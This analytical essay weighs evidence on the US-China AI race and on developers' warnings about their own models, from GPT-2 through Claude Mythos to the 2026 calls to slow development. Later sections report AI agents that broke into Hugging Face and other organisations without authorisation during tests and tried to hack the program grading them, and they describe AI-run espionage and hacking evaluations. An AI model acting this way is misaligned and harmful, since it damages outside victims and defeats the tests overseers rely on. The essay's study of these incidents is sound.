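The quality of Chinese models doesn't settle what the Chinese government intends, though debate about the race often treats it as if it did. DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, the day Trump took office and revoked Biden's executive order on AI. David Sacks said R1 showed that the race was very competitive and that Trump had been right to revoke the order, which Sacks thought hobbled American companies. R1 was good evidence that a Chinese company could compete, but it was no evidence of a state crash programme and had little bearing on whether the order had slowed anyone down.

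A follower can stay close to a leader while spending much less. It knows which methods have worked, and it can read the leader's published research, study openly released models and train its own models on the outputs of better ones. If Chinese models always matched the best American ones eight months later, that would be consistent either with a ministry secretly directing the work or with half a dozen companies competing for customers. Sputnik, similarly, couldn't show how many missiles the Soviet Union had.

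Even if Chinese developers were far behind, China might still have a crash programme that had started recently or was short of chips. A sudden change in that gap would be more informative. If Chinese developers caught up quickly without obviously having more money or chips, state help would be one possible explanation, along with theft and better ideas.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, says that Chinese developers are racing on "efficiency, adoption, and physical integration". A ranking of the most capable models measures what American companies have chosen to compete on. China could trail in that ranking for years and still lead in factory robots or in the share of businesses that use AI, and those might matter more to its economy and its army.

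### The case that the race is real

People can believe in the race without defending what Altman reportedly said in 2017. Aschenbrenner predicted that China would start trying seriously once its leaders understood what AGI could do, so evidence that it has not started yet does not contradict him. Amodei warned about what China could do if it were allowed to build powerful AI first. The absence of a Chinese crash programme does not show that either claim is exaggerated. That depends on how near and how decisive AGI turns out to be.

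Timing strengthens their case. If AGI could arrive suddenly and give its owner a lasting advantage, a government that waited for proof of a Chinese programme would act too late. American intelligence has been late before, as it was with the first Soviet intercontinental missile. But this argument would justify racing against any capable country, whatever that country was doing. It is a reason to prepare for a Chinese effort and to look hard for signs of one, but it isn't evidence that one already exists.

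China might also benefit from an American race without racing itself. The investor Marc Andreessen has argued that American AI laboratories have very poor security, and recalled that Soviet spies in the Manhattan Project helped Moscow build its own bomb, according to Fortune (2024). If he is right about the laboratories, China's spending is a poor guide to the danger, because stealing the technology would cost little. But the remedy would then be better security, because going faster would not help much if Chinese spies could copy the results. Andreessen's firm has mostly cited China to argue for fewer rules.

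The best argument for the chip controls comes, perhaps unintentionally, from Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, who disputes the claim that China is racing to build AGI. Ng explains that Chinese laboratories have fewer advanced chips and less capital, so it would make little sense for them to commit everything to scaling. China's modest approach to AGI may therefore be partly a result of American policy. A supporter of the controls could reasonably say that China is not racing because it cannot, and that selling it more chips would lead it to start.

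Sheehan's account gives some reason to doubt this. He says the AI+ plan closely follows how Chinese leaders imagined the technology six years earlier, well before the controls of October 2022. If so, the emphasis on practical uses came first and the shortage of chips reinforced it. Both explanations could be partly true, and China's use of a plentiful supply of chips would show which mattered more. Ng's constraint was the important one if the government gathered the new chips into a few enormous training centres, while Sheehan was right about the goals if they spread through factories, hospitals and local governments.

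Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a co-author of the paper behind Transformer's article, calls the race towards decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction", partly because it could become self-fulfilling. "Fiction" is too strong, since several Chinese companies say they want AGI and the government wants to lead the world in AI by 2030. His worry that the idea could become self-fulfilling is harder to dismiss. American proposals for a Manhattan Project would give a Chinese official better evidence of a rival's crash programme than Altman reportedly gave the intelligence officials in 2017. At a conference in Shanghai in 2025, one Chinese participant complained that the American goal of global dominance made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety measures.

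## Developers' warnings about their own models: from GPT-2 to Claude Mythos

A company that warns about its own model can test it directly, so it has less excuse for getting the danger wrong than Americans who describe China's plans for AI, who have to rely on second-hand evidence. In The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom*, Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, suggests several reasons a company might want people to think its product is dangerous. Investors may assume that a technology able to destroy the world must be worth a lot. Fear easily attracts attention and lets a company present itself as the careful one. It can also lead to rules that burden competitors, including those who publish "open" models for anyone to download. Ng openly supports open models. He also concedes that the motives behind any one person's warning are hard to guess, and prefers to argue about policies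 on their merits.

### GPT-2 in 2019

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any text in fluent prose. It published only the smallest of four versions because it feared that people would misuse the larger ones. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI explained that releasing the model in stages gave it time to study risks and benefits before each larger version came out. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, records that a medium version followed in May, a large one in August and the full model in November.

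The announcement drew much attention to OpenAI, and critics accused it of seeking publicity. The company had no language model on sale in 2019, so holding one back cost it little revenue and was only weak evidence that it believed its own warning. The delay was also hard to enforce. According to CSET, several outside researchers reproduced the model in whole or in part during the year, and one of them, Connor Leahy, defiantly announced that he would publish his copy.

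In August, OpenAI wrote that it planned to release the full GPT-2 model within a few months, unless a research partner's findings or malicious use of the August version gave it reason not to. When it released the full model in November, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing (fraudulent messages that trick people into giving away passwords), but had found no actual cases.

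OpenAI's partners found some potential for harm in GPT-2. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could adapt it to produce propaganda for ideologies such as white supremacy and jihadism. OpenAI's own detector recognised about 95 per cent of the full model's text, but the company thought the detector too unreliable to use alone. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's writing out of 10. The medium version scored 6.07, the large version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI gave the small difference between the large and full models as a reason for publishing the full one.

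The lack of known misuse doesn't show that the warning was wrong, because OpenAI had withheld the full model for those nine months and admitted that it could not be aware of every threat. The Cornell scores don't show that either, since people found the full model clearly more convincing than the medium one, though only marginally more convincing than the large one. OpenAI did not exaggerate by describing a possible danger and taking a precaution, and it also published results that weakened its case for caution.

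### The espionage campaign of 2025

By 2025 people were using AI models as agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools and only occasional instructions. On 13 November that year Anthropic reported in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) that hackers had used its Claude models in this way, in an operation it had detected in mid-September. According to the report, the hackers tried to break into roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a handful of cases. Anthropic attributed the campaign with high confidence to a group sponsored by the Chinese state.

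Anthropic said the AI had done 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six decision points in each campaign. It believed this was the first documented large-scale cyberattack "executed without substantial human intervention". It first said that the AI had made thousands of requests per second, but a day later corrected this to thousands of requests in total, often several per second. The mistake made the attack sound much faster than it was, but the quick correction suggests an honest error.

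Admitting that spies used its product embarrasses a company and may worry its customers, but Anthropic also had something to gain. It argued that the abilities that made Claude useful to attackers also made it crucial for defence, which is an argument for buying Claude. The report also gave politicians a reason to regulate, and The Decoder reports that Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, called for tougher rules in response. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Unveils AI-Driven Online Espionage Plot, But Meta's AI Expert Disagrees* quotes Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, telling Murphy that he was "being played by people who want regulatory capture". LeCun thought that companies were using dubious studies to have open models regulated out of existence. He had an interest too, since Meta had published open models.

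LeCun's charge was mainly about motive, while security researchers criticized the evidence. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the digital traces that intruders leave behind. Investigators usually publish these so that other defenders can look for the same attack, according to *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*. Beaumont also said that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and that defenders could already detect them. Heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* says another researcher, Daniel Card, called the report a "marketing stunt", and The Stack quotes a consultant who described it as "90% Flex 10% Value".

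Anthropic's own head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, gave the best reason to discount the headline claim that the hacking campaign was autonomous. He told CyberScoop, in *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, that people had built the software framework that directed Claude, and that this was the hardest part of the system. A person also had to review Claude's findings before it could go on to the next stage. Klein estimated that the same work would have taken a team of about ten people without Claude, but said the campaign was "not fully automatic or fully agentic".

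The figure of 80 to 90 per cent may be accurate for the work done once an attack was under way. In the two examples that Anthropic gave, Claude worked for hours while the operator spent between two and 20 minutes reviewing and approving. But the figure seems to leave out the work of building the framework, so the phrase "without substantial human intervention" went further than Anthropic's evidence supported. It was a fairly mild exaggeration, because Anthropic described the human role in the full report and admitted that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. CyberScoop added its own exaggeration, beginning its article by saying that Anthropic claimed at least 30 breaches, when the company had reported about 30 targets and a handful of successes.

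Congress took the report seriously but described the operation more carefully. House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025) called it "partially autonomous" in its title. Anthropic's Logan Graham repeated the estimate of 80 to 90 per cent to two subcommittees in December, according to IAPP's *US House subcommittees explore cybersecurity implications of AI, quantum computing*. According to the official record, House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), Andrew Ogles, the Republican chairing the hearing, said it was "not about slowing innovation". Shri Thanedar, a Democrat, criticised President Trump in his opening statement for letting Nvidia sell advanced chips to China. Neither proposed the restrictions on open models that LeCun feared.

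The outside evidence that such an attack was possible is clearer than the outside evidence for Anthropic's account of this one. Earlier in 2025, researchers at New York University built a similar framework around a publicly available version of ChatGPT and automated large parts of a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of hacking campaigns, lists the operation Anthropic reported and attributes it to an actor with a "likely China nexus", but its description closely follows Anthropic's and may not reflect separate evidence.

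Klein said that Anthropic had shared the indicators privately with technology firms and research laboratories, so some outsiders may have been able to check parts of the story. In public, he based the attribution to China on similarities to earlier Chinese operations, the choice of targets, and the hackers' working hours, which were nine to six with weekends off. These clues are reasonable, though an impostor could imitate some of them. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use an American model when they had their own private ones. She suggested that they might have wanted Washington to notice. If so, the attack was partly a demonstration for a rival government, and Anthropic helped it reach that government by publicizing it.

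Anthropic (2026) has since described further campaigns in which individuals and small groups used AI to do work that once took many skilled people. One was a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations, according to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*. These cases make the 2025 report more plausible, but most of the evidence again comes from the company's own records.

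### What Anthropic claimed about Mythos

In February 2026 the International AI Safety Report, a review by a large group of experts, found that AI systems still could not reliably carry out long, multi-stage attacks without human help, TechInformed reports. On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that seemed to have changed this. The company said the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could use), including some in every major operating system and web browser.

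Anthropic restricted the model to selected companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had a similar tool. It called this Project Glasswing and offered up to $100 million in free use of the model. The claims about the model prompted Jerome Powell, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, to call an emergency meeting with the heads of America's largest banks.

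Sceptics responded within days. AISLE, a company that sells AI security tools, said that small, cheap models could reproduce much of the analysis that Anthropic had showcased. LeCun replied to AISLE's post that the Mythos drama was "BS from self-delusion", according to Telecom Live's *Meta’s most-popular former employee and father of AI Yann LeCun*. Self-delusion implies sincerity, which his November accusation of scaring a senator to hobble competitors did not. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and frequent critic of the industry, called the threat "overblown" and said that he felt "to a certain degree" that the public had been played. He argued that the model was close to the existing trend in AI capability, so no sudden leap justified the alarm.

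### What the British institute found

The UK government's AI Security Institute could test Mythos itself, which nobody outside OpenAI could do with the full GPT-2 in February 2019. Its main test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely. The institute estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours. In April, the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Mythos also succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level exercises that no model could complete before April 2025.

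A month later, the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported results for a newer version of Mythos and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The second simulation in the table, Cooling Tower, imitates a network that controls industrial equipment.

| Model | Attempts that finished the 32-step attack | Attempts that finished Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | None | None |
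| Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | None |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | None |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Each version of Mythos made only ten attempts at the 32-step attack, so the newer one's better result could be due to chance. If the two were equally good, and had nine successes between them in 20 attempts, chance alone would put the newer one at least this far ahead nearly one time in five. A real improvement is more likely because the newer version also completed Cooling Tower, which no model had finished before.

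The simulated networks had no staff watching for intruders and lacked defensive software that real companies often have. The testers did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off an alarm. They also gave it access to the network at the start and told it to attack. The institute therefore concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended systems once someone had got it inside, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. A bank's main systems are presumably well defended, so the tests could neither confirm nor rule out the fear behind the emergency meeting.

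The tests probably understated the danger in one respect, because the institute limited how much computing each attempt could use, and a wealthy attacker could pay for more. Mythos was still improving when it reached the limit.

### Whether Mythos was ahead of the trend

The first results could support either Marcus or Anthropic. Mythos completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model at the time. On that measure, the improvement was clear but ordinary. Yet Mythos sometimes finished the attack and Opus never did, and attackers care mostly about finishing. The gap was even smaller on simpler exercises. UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?* points out that Mythos did about as well as several other leading models on the institute's "apprentice" tasks, completing more than 85 per cent of them. But a test that several models already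 do well on reveals little about which is best.

The institute also estimates the length of the hacking tasks models can complete, measured by how long a human expert would take. In November 2025 it thought this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised that to 4.7 months. Mythos and GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded both trends. However, the institute had only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and the two models solved nearly all of them, so it could not tell how far ahead of the trends they were. It also did not know whether their results were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

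The broadest public comparison is *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. It combined about 15 tests into a single index and found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. Epoch AI also found that some people had thought the two models equal partly because some early tests used a preliminary version of Mythos that was weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners in April.

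Most of these tests measure how well a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. On that skill the evidence is against Marcus, though he was writing in April, before Epoch AI had published its index. If the institute's doubling time of 4.7 months applied, a model that arrived seven months early could handle tasks nearly three times as long as expected. The trend would still have produced an equally capable model by about November, so Marcus had a point if he meant that the danger was coming regardless of Anthropic. But losing seven months would matter a lot to someone who has to repair a bank's software.

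Anthropic's claim about finding new flaws is harder to assess, because no suitable test still distinguishes the best models from one another. Epoch AI found that the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 notable organisations was 142 per cent above its 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. The increase coincided with the release of Mythos, but also with a huge rise in spending on the search for flaws. Older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on running them.

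Reports from users give evidence both for and against the warnings. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, judged Mythos to be as capable as elite security researchers, although the model found no new kinds of flaw. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said that the leading models had done a year's worth of security testing in less than three weeks. Both took part in Project Glasswing, and Palo Alto Networks credited OpenAI's models as well as Anthropic's.

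In curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was notably better at finding problems than earlier tools. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that earlier AI tools had already found what Mythos would have found. Curl may also have had few flaws left to find. AISLE's result is similarly limited as evidence against Mythos, because recognising a flaw in a given piece of code can be much easier than finding it among millions of lines.

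Anthropic claimed that Mythos was a leap in both finding and exploiting flaws. Epoch AI concludes that it was a large advance in exploiting them, and that its advantage in finding them was mainly that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious. Anthropic's claim about exploiting flaws has held up well, but its claim about finding them may have been somewhat too strong.

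### Whether the restriction was marketing

OpenAI had given up little by delaying GPT-2, but Anthropic was already selling Claude to businesses and could presumably have charged a high price for Mythos. It gave up revenue by keeping the model off general sale, which is evidence that it believed the danger was real. But the loss is easy to overstate, because Project Glasswing gave the model to some of the world's richest companies, which might become paying customers, and the restriction made news around the world. Outsiders do not know whether the publicity was worth more than the lost sales, and Anthropic may not know either.

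Michael Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, argues that the risks can be real and still help to sell the technology, especially when OpenAI and Anthropic are both considering enormous share sales (Serazio, 2026, *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*). A company worth a trillion dollars needs a product that sounds powerful enough to justify the price. The argument is persuasive about incentives, but it would apply equally to true and false warnings.

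Anthropic had a plausible reason besides publicity to restrict access to Mythos, because organisations need time to repair flaws in their software. Epoch AI thinks wide access would probably have forced them to make repairs much faster to avoid a big increase in successful attacks. Some critics have pointed out that OpenAI released GPT-5.5 without a catastrophe. That is some evidence against the most frightening predictions for Mythos, but GPT-5.5 was weaker than the version of Mythos that Anthropic was holding back.

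Other models have since matched some of Mythos's abilities. According to Fortune (2026), researchers found that GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model, could spot many of the same flaws. There was no sign that it could combine them into working attacks by itself, as Mythos could, but Fortune expected that some open model would do so within months. If that is right, the restriction on Mythos could only have delayed wider access to this ability. By July, some security professionals were frustrated that extreme positions dominated the discussion, according to the Washington Examiner's *Security expert*, whose own headline dismisses Anthropic's warnings as "pure hype".

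### The suspension of June 2026

In June Anthropic released the models Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. That month the Trump administration used export controls to stop foreign nationals from using Anthropic's most advanced models, then restored access by the beginning of July. The immediate issue was a White House report that people could get around Fable's safeguards. Katie Moussouris, who runs the company Luta Security, read the report at Anthropic's request and said she was not paid. In an Atlantic article that Willison (2026) quotes, she said the report described ordinary defensive work, with the model "working as intended". Anthropic chose her to read it, but her objection suggests that the government's evidence was weaker than its action implied.

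A column in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, blamed Anthropic for part of its trouble because the company kept telling people that its models would destroy jobs and cause a cybersecurity disaster, and governments like neither. The column advised Anthropic to agree to review its safeguards when asked, and to stop talking about how dangerous its models were. Stopping such talk would probably have helped Anthropic with the White House, but if the danger is real, it would also have meant hiding what the company knows from the public.

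The warnings were probably not the only cause. Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?* quotes an unnamed source familiar with the administration's thinking, who told Axios that Anthropic had communicated badly with officials and failed to appreciate their ideological differences. A government that already distrusted the company could have used its warnings as a justification. Either way, the April announcement, which impressed customers and investors, had helped make Anthropic a target by June.

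The episode also complicates the charge of regulatory capture. LeCun had said in November that companies like Anthropic were frightening politicians into rules that would shut out open models. But the ban restricted Anthropic's own closed models and gave foreign customers a new reason to choose open ones. LeCun opposed the ban too. According to TechCentral.ie, he told a trade fair in Paris that it was a tool of power, compared it to banning the printing press and predicted that it would have little effect. The ban shows that a company cannot control what a government does with its warnings, but Anthropic may still have wanted rules that would help it, since a plan can backfire.

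### The intrusions disclosed from July 2026

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed an attack on its systems. OpenAI then found that its agents had probably carried out the attack during a test of their hacking ability, according to its incident report that August. At the end of July Anthropic disclosed that its models, including Mythos 5, had broken into three outside organisations during tests that had not been set up properly, the Anadolu Agency reported. Nobody had authorised the attack on Hugging Face or the three other intrusions.

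The Hugging Face case is better corroborated than the espionage report of 2025. The victim reported the attack before OpenAI knew that it was responsible, and METR, which did not build the models, later investigated the agents' behaviour. The intrusions also happened on real systems, so they partly answer the objection that leading models had succeeded only against simulated companies that no one was defending. They are not evidence that the models could defeat the best-defended networks, and they do not settle how good Mythos Preview was at finding flaws in April.

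These disclosures are harder to explain as marketing. A developer might like people to think that its model could break into a company, but it is unlikely to want to admit that the model did so by accident. The admission exposes it to lawsuits and investigations, and suggests that it does not fully control its product. The developer might still have selfish reasons to disclose, for instance because the victim would have found out anyway. But the intrusions are evidence of what the models can do, whatever the reason for disclosing them.

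These cases also revealed a danger that had received less attention in the public argument over Mythos, which was mostly about criminals and spies getting hold of a powerful tool. The developers were running the models themselves, and the models went beyond what anyone had allowed. Restricting sales to trusted customers does not prevent this. Transformer's *A secret AI framework won’t work* summarises an article by Shakeel Hashim, which concluded that developers needed better testing practices and should learn to make models reliably follow human intentions before training more powerful ones. By September the heads of both companies were calling for the industry to slow down.

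## The September 2026 call to slow AI development

The developers' earlier warnings were about particular models they had built and could test. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made the broader claim that the whole industry was improving its models faster than anyone could make them safe. The heads of rival companies agreed with him. Most of the evidence for this claim is about models that do not exist yet, so the claim is more like the scientists' warnings about nuclear winter than the argument over Mythos.

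### A letter, a resignation and an essay

At the end of July, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development. According to The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, Amodei signed, as did several chief scientists and co-founders. Critics called the statement virtue signalling, naive about China and an attempt at regulatory capture. They also asked why the industry needed Washington to stop work that it could, in theory, stop by itself. A company that stops alone loses its place to the others. That is a good reason to want a common rule, but companies can also use it as an excuse to do nothing until there is one.

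On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years there and at OpenAI working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. His post on X announcing his departure drew more than 125 million views, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up*. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* also quotes him as saying that executives choose sensible-sounding words for the press and admit their fear in private. His claim implies that executives understate their fear in public, rather than exaggerating the danger as critics usually allege.

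Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), replied publicly that Coxon was correct. His own estimate, not the company's, was a more than 10 per cent chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade, or by about 2036. Coxon had been talking about 2030 or so. Hubinger added that current models posed no such threat, and Coxon also told CNN that there was no risk of extinction "right now". Hubinger also said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in nearly every field.

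In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. One was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. He said this had made progress drastically faster since about the summer. The other was July's attack on Hugging Face, in which the swarm of OpenAI agents had also tried to hack the program grading them. He worried that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm that behaved as badly could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought the damage might reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

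Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed the same day and promised to admit outside evaluators on the terms Amodei had proposed, according to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026). Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote that "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan, and that Musk mentioned no policy.

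### What the essay asked for

Amodei wanted companies to take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and outsiders to confirm that they had. He did not ask anyone to stop training models. He wrote that a pause made little sense when campaigners first proposed it in 2023, because researchers could not learn much about the dangers of strong models from the weak ones of that time. He argued that researchers could now make very good use of an extra year or two.

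His plan had three steps:

1. Every leading developer would give a team of independent evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access that employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China.

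The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that the evaluators would have desks, badges and company laptops, and could check whether a company trains its models as it claims. The second step would need an exemption from antitrust law, since competitors may not normally agree to hold back their products. For the third step, The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* reports that Amodei described four levels of agreement with China. In order, they were a ban on AI help for biological weapons, tests of powerful models before release, a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, and a full pause, which he considered unlikely because it would be hard to verify.

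He also wanted to hold China back. The United States would keep restricting exports of advanced chips and chipmaking machines, and would act against smuggling and Chinese use of data centres abroad. It would also protect its models from theft and from unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a better one. Four days before the essay appeared, three US security agencies accused DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese companies of doing this to American models, including Claude, as The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race* reports.

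These proposals would affect Anthropic's business in very different ways:

| Proposal | What it would cost Anthropic | How Anthropic could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders would see its mistakes | Reputation, and the same burden on rivals if it became law |
| Limits agreed between companies | Slower improvement of its own models | Rivals would slow down while it was in a strong position |
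| Chip and equipment controls | Very little | Chinese competitors would stay short of computing power |
| Curbs on distillation | Very little | Copying Claude cheaply would become harder |

### How far a lead over China would stretch

Amodei argued that democracies could slow down only by as much as their companies were ahead, because otherwise Chinese projects would overtake them. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts that lead at six or seven months. On that estimate, democracies could gain about half a year by slowing down without China, but Amodei hoped for a year or two. The rest would require an agreement with China or a longer lead.

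This explains why the restrictions on China were part of an essay about slowing down. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not distill American models or copy methods that American companies had already proved. Even stopping both completely would therefore give Amodei only a little more than the lower end of what he wanted. He thought it would take three to five years of widening the lead to create more room for negotiation, but in his warning about the internet he gave the world a year at most.

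ChinaTalk also argues that Amodei's rule may be too strict. If Chinese companies gain about six months from following American ones, and American companies hold back each new model for six more months, the Chinese companies lose about six months of new models to learn from, so the gap might hardly change. This is one analyst's estimate of something nobody has tried, but it weakens the assumption that every month of American caution lets China gain a month. Coxon made a related complaint that people used excessive fear of OpenAI and China to justify going faster.

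The essay's most exaggerated sentence was probably Amodei's claim that Chinese projects "will run the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing". He wrote it after endorsing a warning by the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, that a Chinese lead would be gravely dangerous. Yet his main evidence was that an American company had lost control of its agents, and he wrote that similar, less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. Hubinger had just said that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence. American companies may be more careful than Chinese ones, but Amodei's evidence did not show that they were preventing the problem.

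Amodei added that even if the Chinese avoided those risks, they would be able to dominate democracies militarily, for example with drones. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States must keep up with China but thinks Amodei asserts this claim more than he demonstrates it. A better model is not enough to build drones, which also require minerals, factories and trained engineers. Bauschard asks what China would have to lead in, by how much and for how long, and Amodei's claim could be true for some answers and false for others. Bauschard also warns that if the American lead widens, Beijing might think it is running out of time to act, which could provoke the conflict the lead was supposed to deter.

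Amodei modelled his proposed speed limit on recursive self-improvement on the Cold War SALT agreements on missiles. The New Indian Express column objects that satellites can count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering questions about recipes. Embedded evaluators could see the difference, but China would have to let them in. The column also cites a mathematical model of a two-sided race by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one case, the leader would pause but the follower would use the pause to catch up. According to the column, that situation ends if the follower comes to see catastrophe as more harmful, but taking away its chips does not end it.

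If that is right, anyone who wants a treaty has a strong incentive to make the danger look as large as possible in Beijing. Amodei's essay was badly suited to this because it combined the warning with measures to keep China behind. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman responded to the essay by condemning fearmongering.

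### Campaigners who wanted binding limits

Some campaigners thought Amodei had asked for far too little. Alex Amadori of ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on superintelligence, had already objected to an essay Amodei published in June. He argued that governments must restrict the development of powerful AI worldwide, and not just its deployment, "if we are to survive". The attack on Hugging Face gives some support to his point about deployment, because OpenAI's agents carried it out during a test and not while working for a customer. His claim about survival goes much further. Like the 1946 title One World or None, it assumes that only two outcomes are possible.

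The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, made a more detailed proposal. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its researcher Eli Lifland (2026) called for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States was serious. The two countries would then negotiate an international slowdown. He named two existing drafts for this, Plan A and Plan S. If China seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would resume, but only as fast as needed to stay ahead.

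AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* says the US government could order such a pause with almost no preparation. Its simplest option is a temporary ban on improving the most capable models, including those that companies use only internally. Coxon also suggested this kind of ban.

Lifland was responding to a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November. In it, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing in general. He still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", and said the right choices could make the risks very small.

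The two men differ mainly over how long it would take to make superintelligence safe. Lifland thinks it needs many years of slowdown, more than the American lead allows, so an agreement with China is probably unavoidable. Amodei seems to think that a shorter delay in the United States could achieve most of what is needed. Neither gives a calculation, and it is hard to see how anyone could, since nobody has solved the problem. Each man's estimate also suits his position, though that doesn't prove either of them wrong. Lifland is campaigning for a treaty, which is easier to justify if the problem is hard, and Amodei runs an AI company, which needs the problem to be solvable while it keeps building.

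### Capture, share prices and distraction

The accusation of regulatory capture was about a year old by then. In 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Jones (2025) reported in *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC*. After the November essay, Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, made a similar case in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). He argued that rules for companies that can afford large legal teams let those companies write the rules and keep later entrants out. Trump had asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. One answer comes from the economist George Stigler, who argued some 50 years ago that industries usually acquire regulation and use it for their own benefit.

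A company trying to capture its regulator would likely ask for rules that hurt its competitors and burden it little. The chip controls and the curbs on distillation fit that description well, and the antitrust exemption deserves suspicion, because antitrust law exists to prevent competitors from agreeing to hold back output. The other proposals fit badly, because evaluators inside Anthropic could embarrass it, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement would bind Anthropic, whose own AI writes more than 80 per cent of the code the company adds to its systems. Capture may explain some of the plan, but a company that wanted only capture could have left out the most burdensome parts.

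The essay also came as Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public. Karpf (2026) observes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the company was winning the race it wanted to slow, had been profitable for two straight quarters, and was boasting of a potential market worth $30 trillion. Investors might well take a warning about the power of AI as a reason to buy, but they might also dislike a promise to improve the product more slowly. Amodei tried to reassure them by writing that coordinated pacing need not sacrifice "commercial advantage".

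The essay's timing is weak evidence of motive, because Amodei would have had reason to write in September whether he was being honest or calculating. Anthropic had filed a draft prospectus in June, and the employees' letter, the attack on Hugging Face and Coxon's resignation all followed before the essay appeared.

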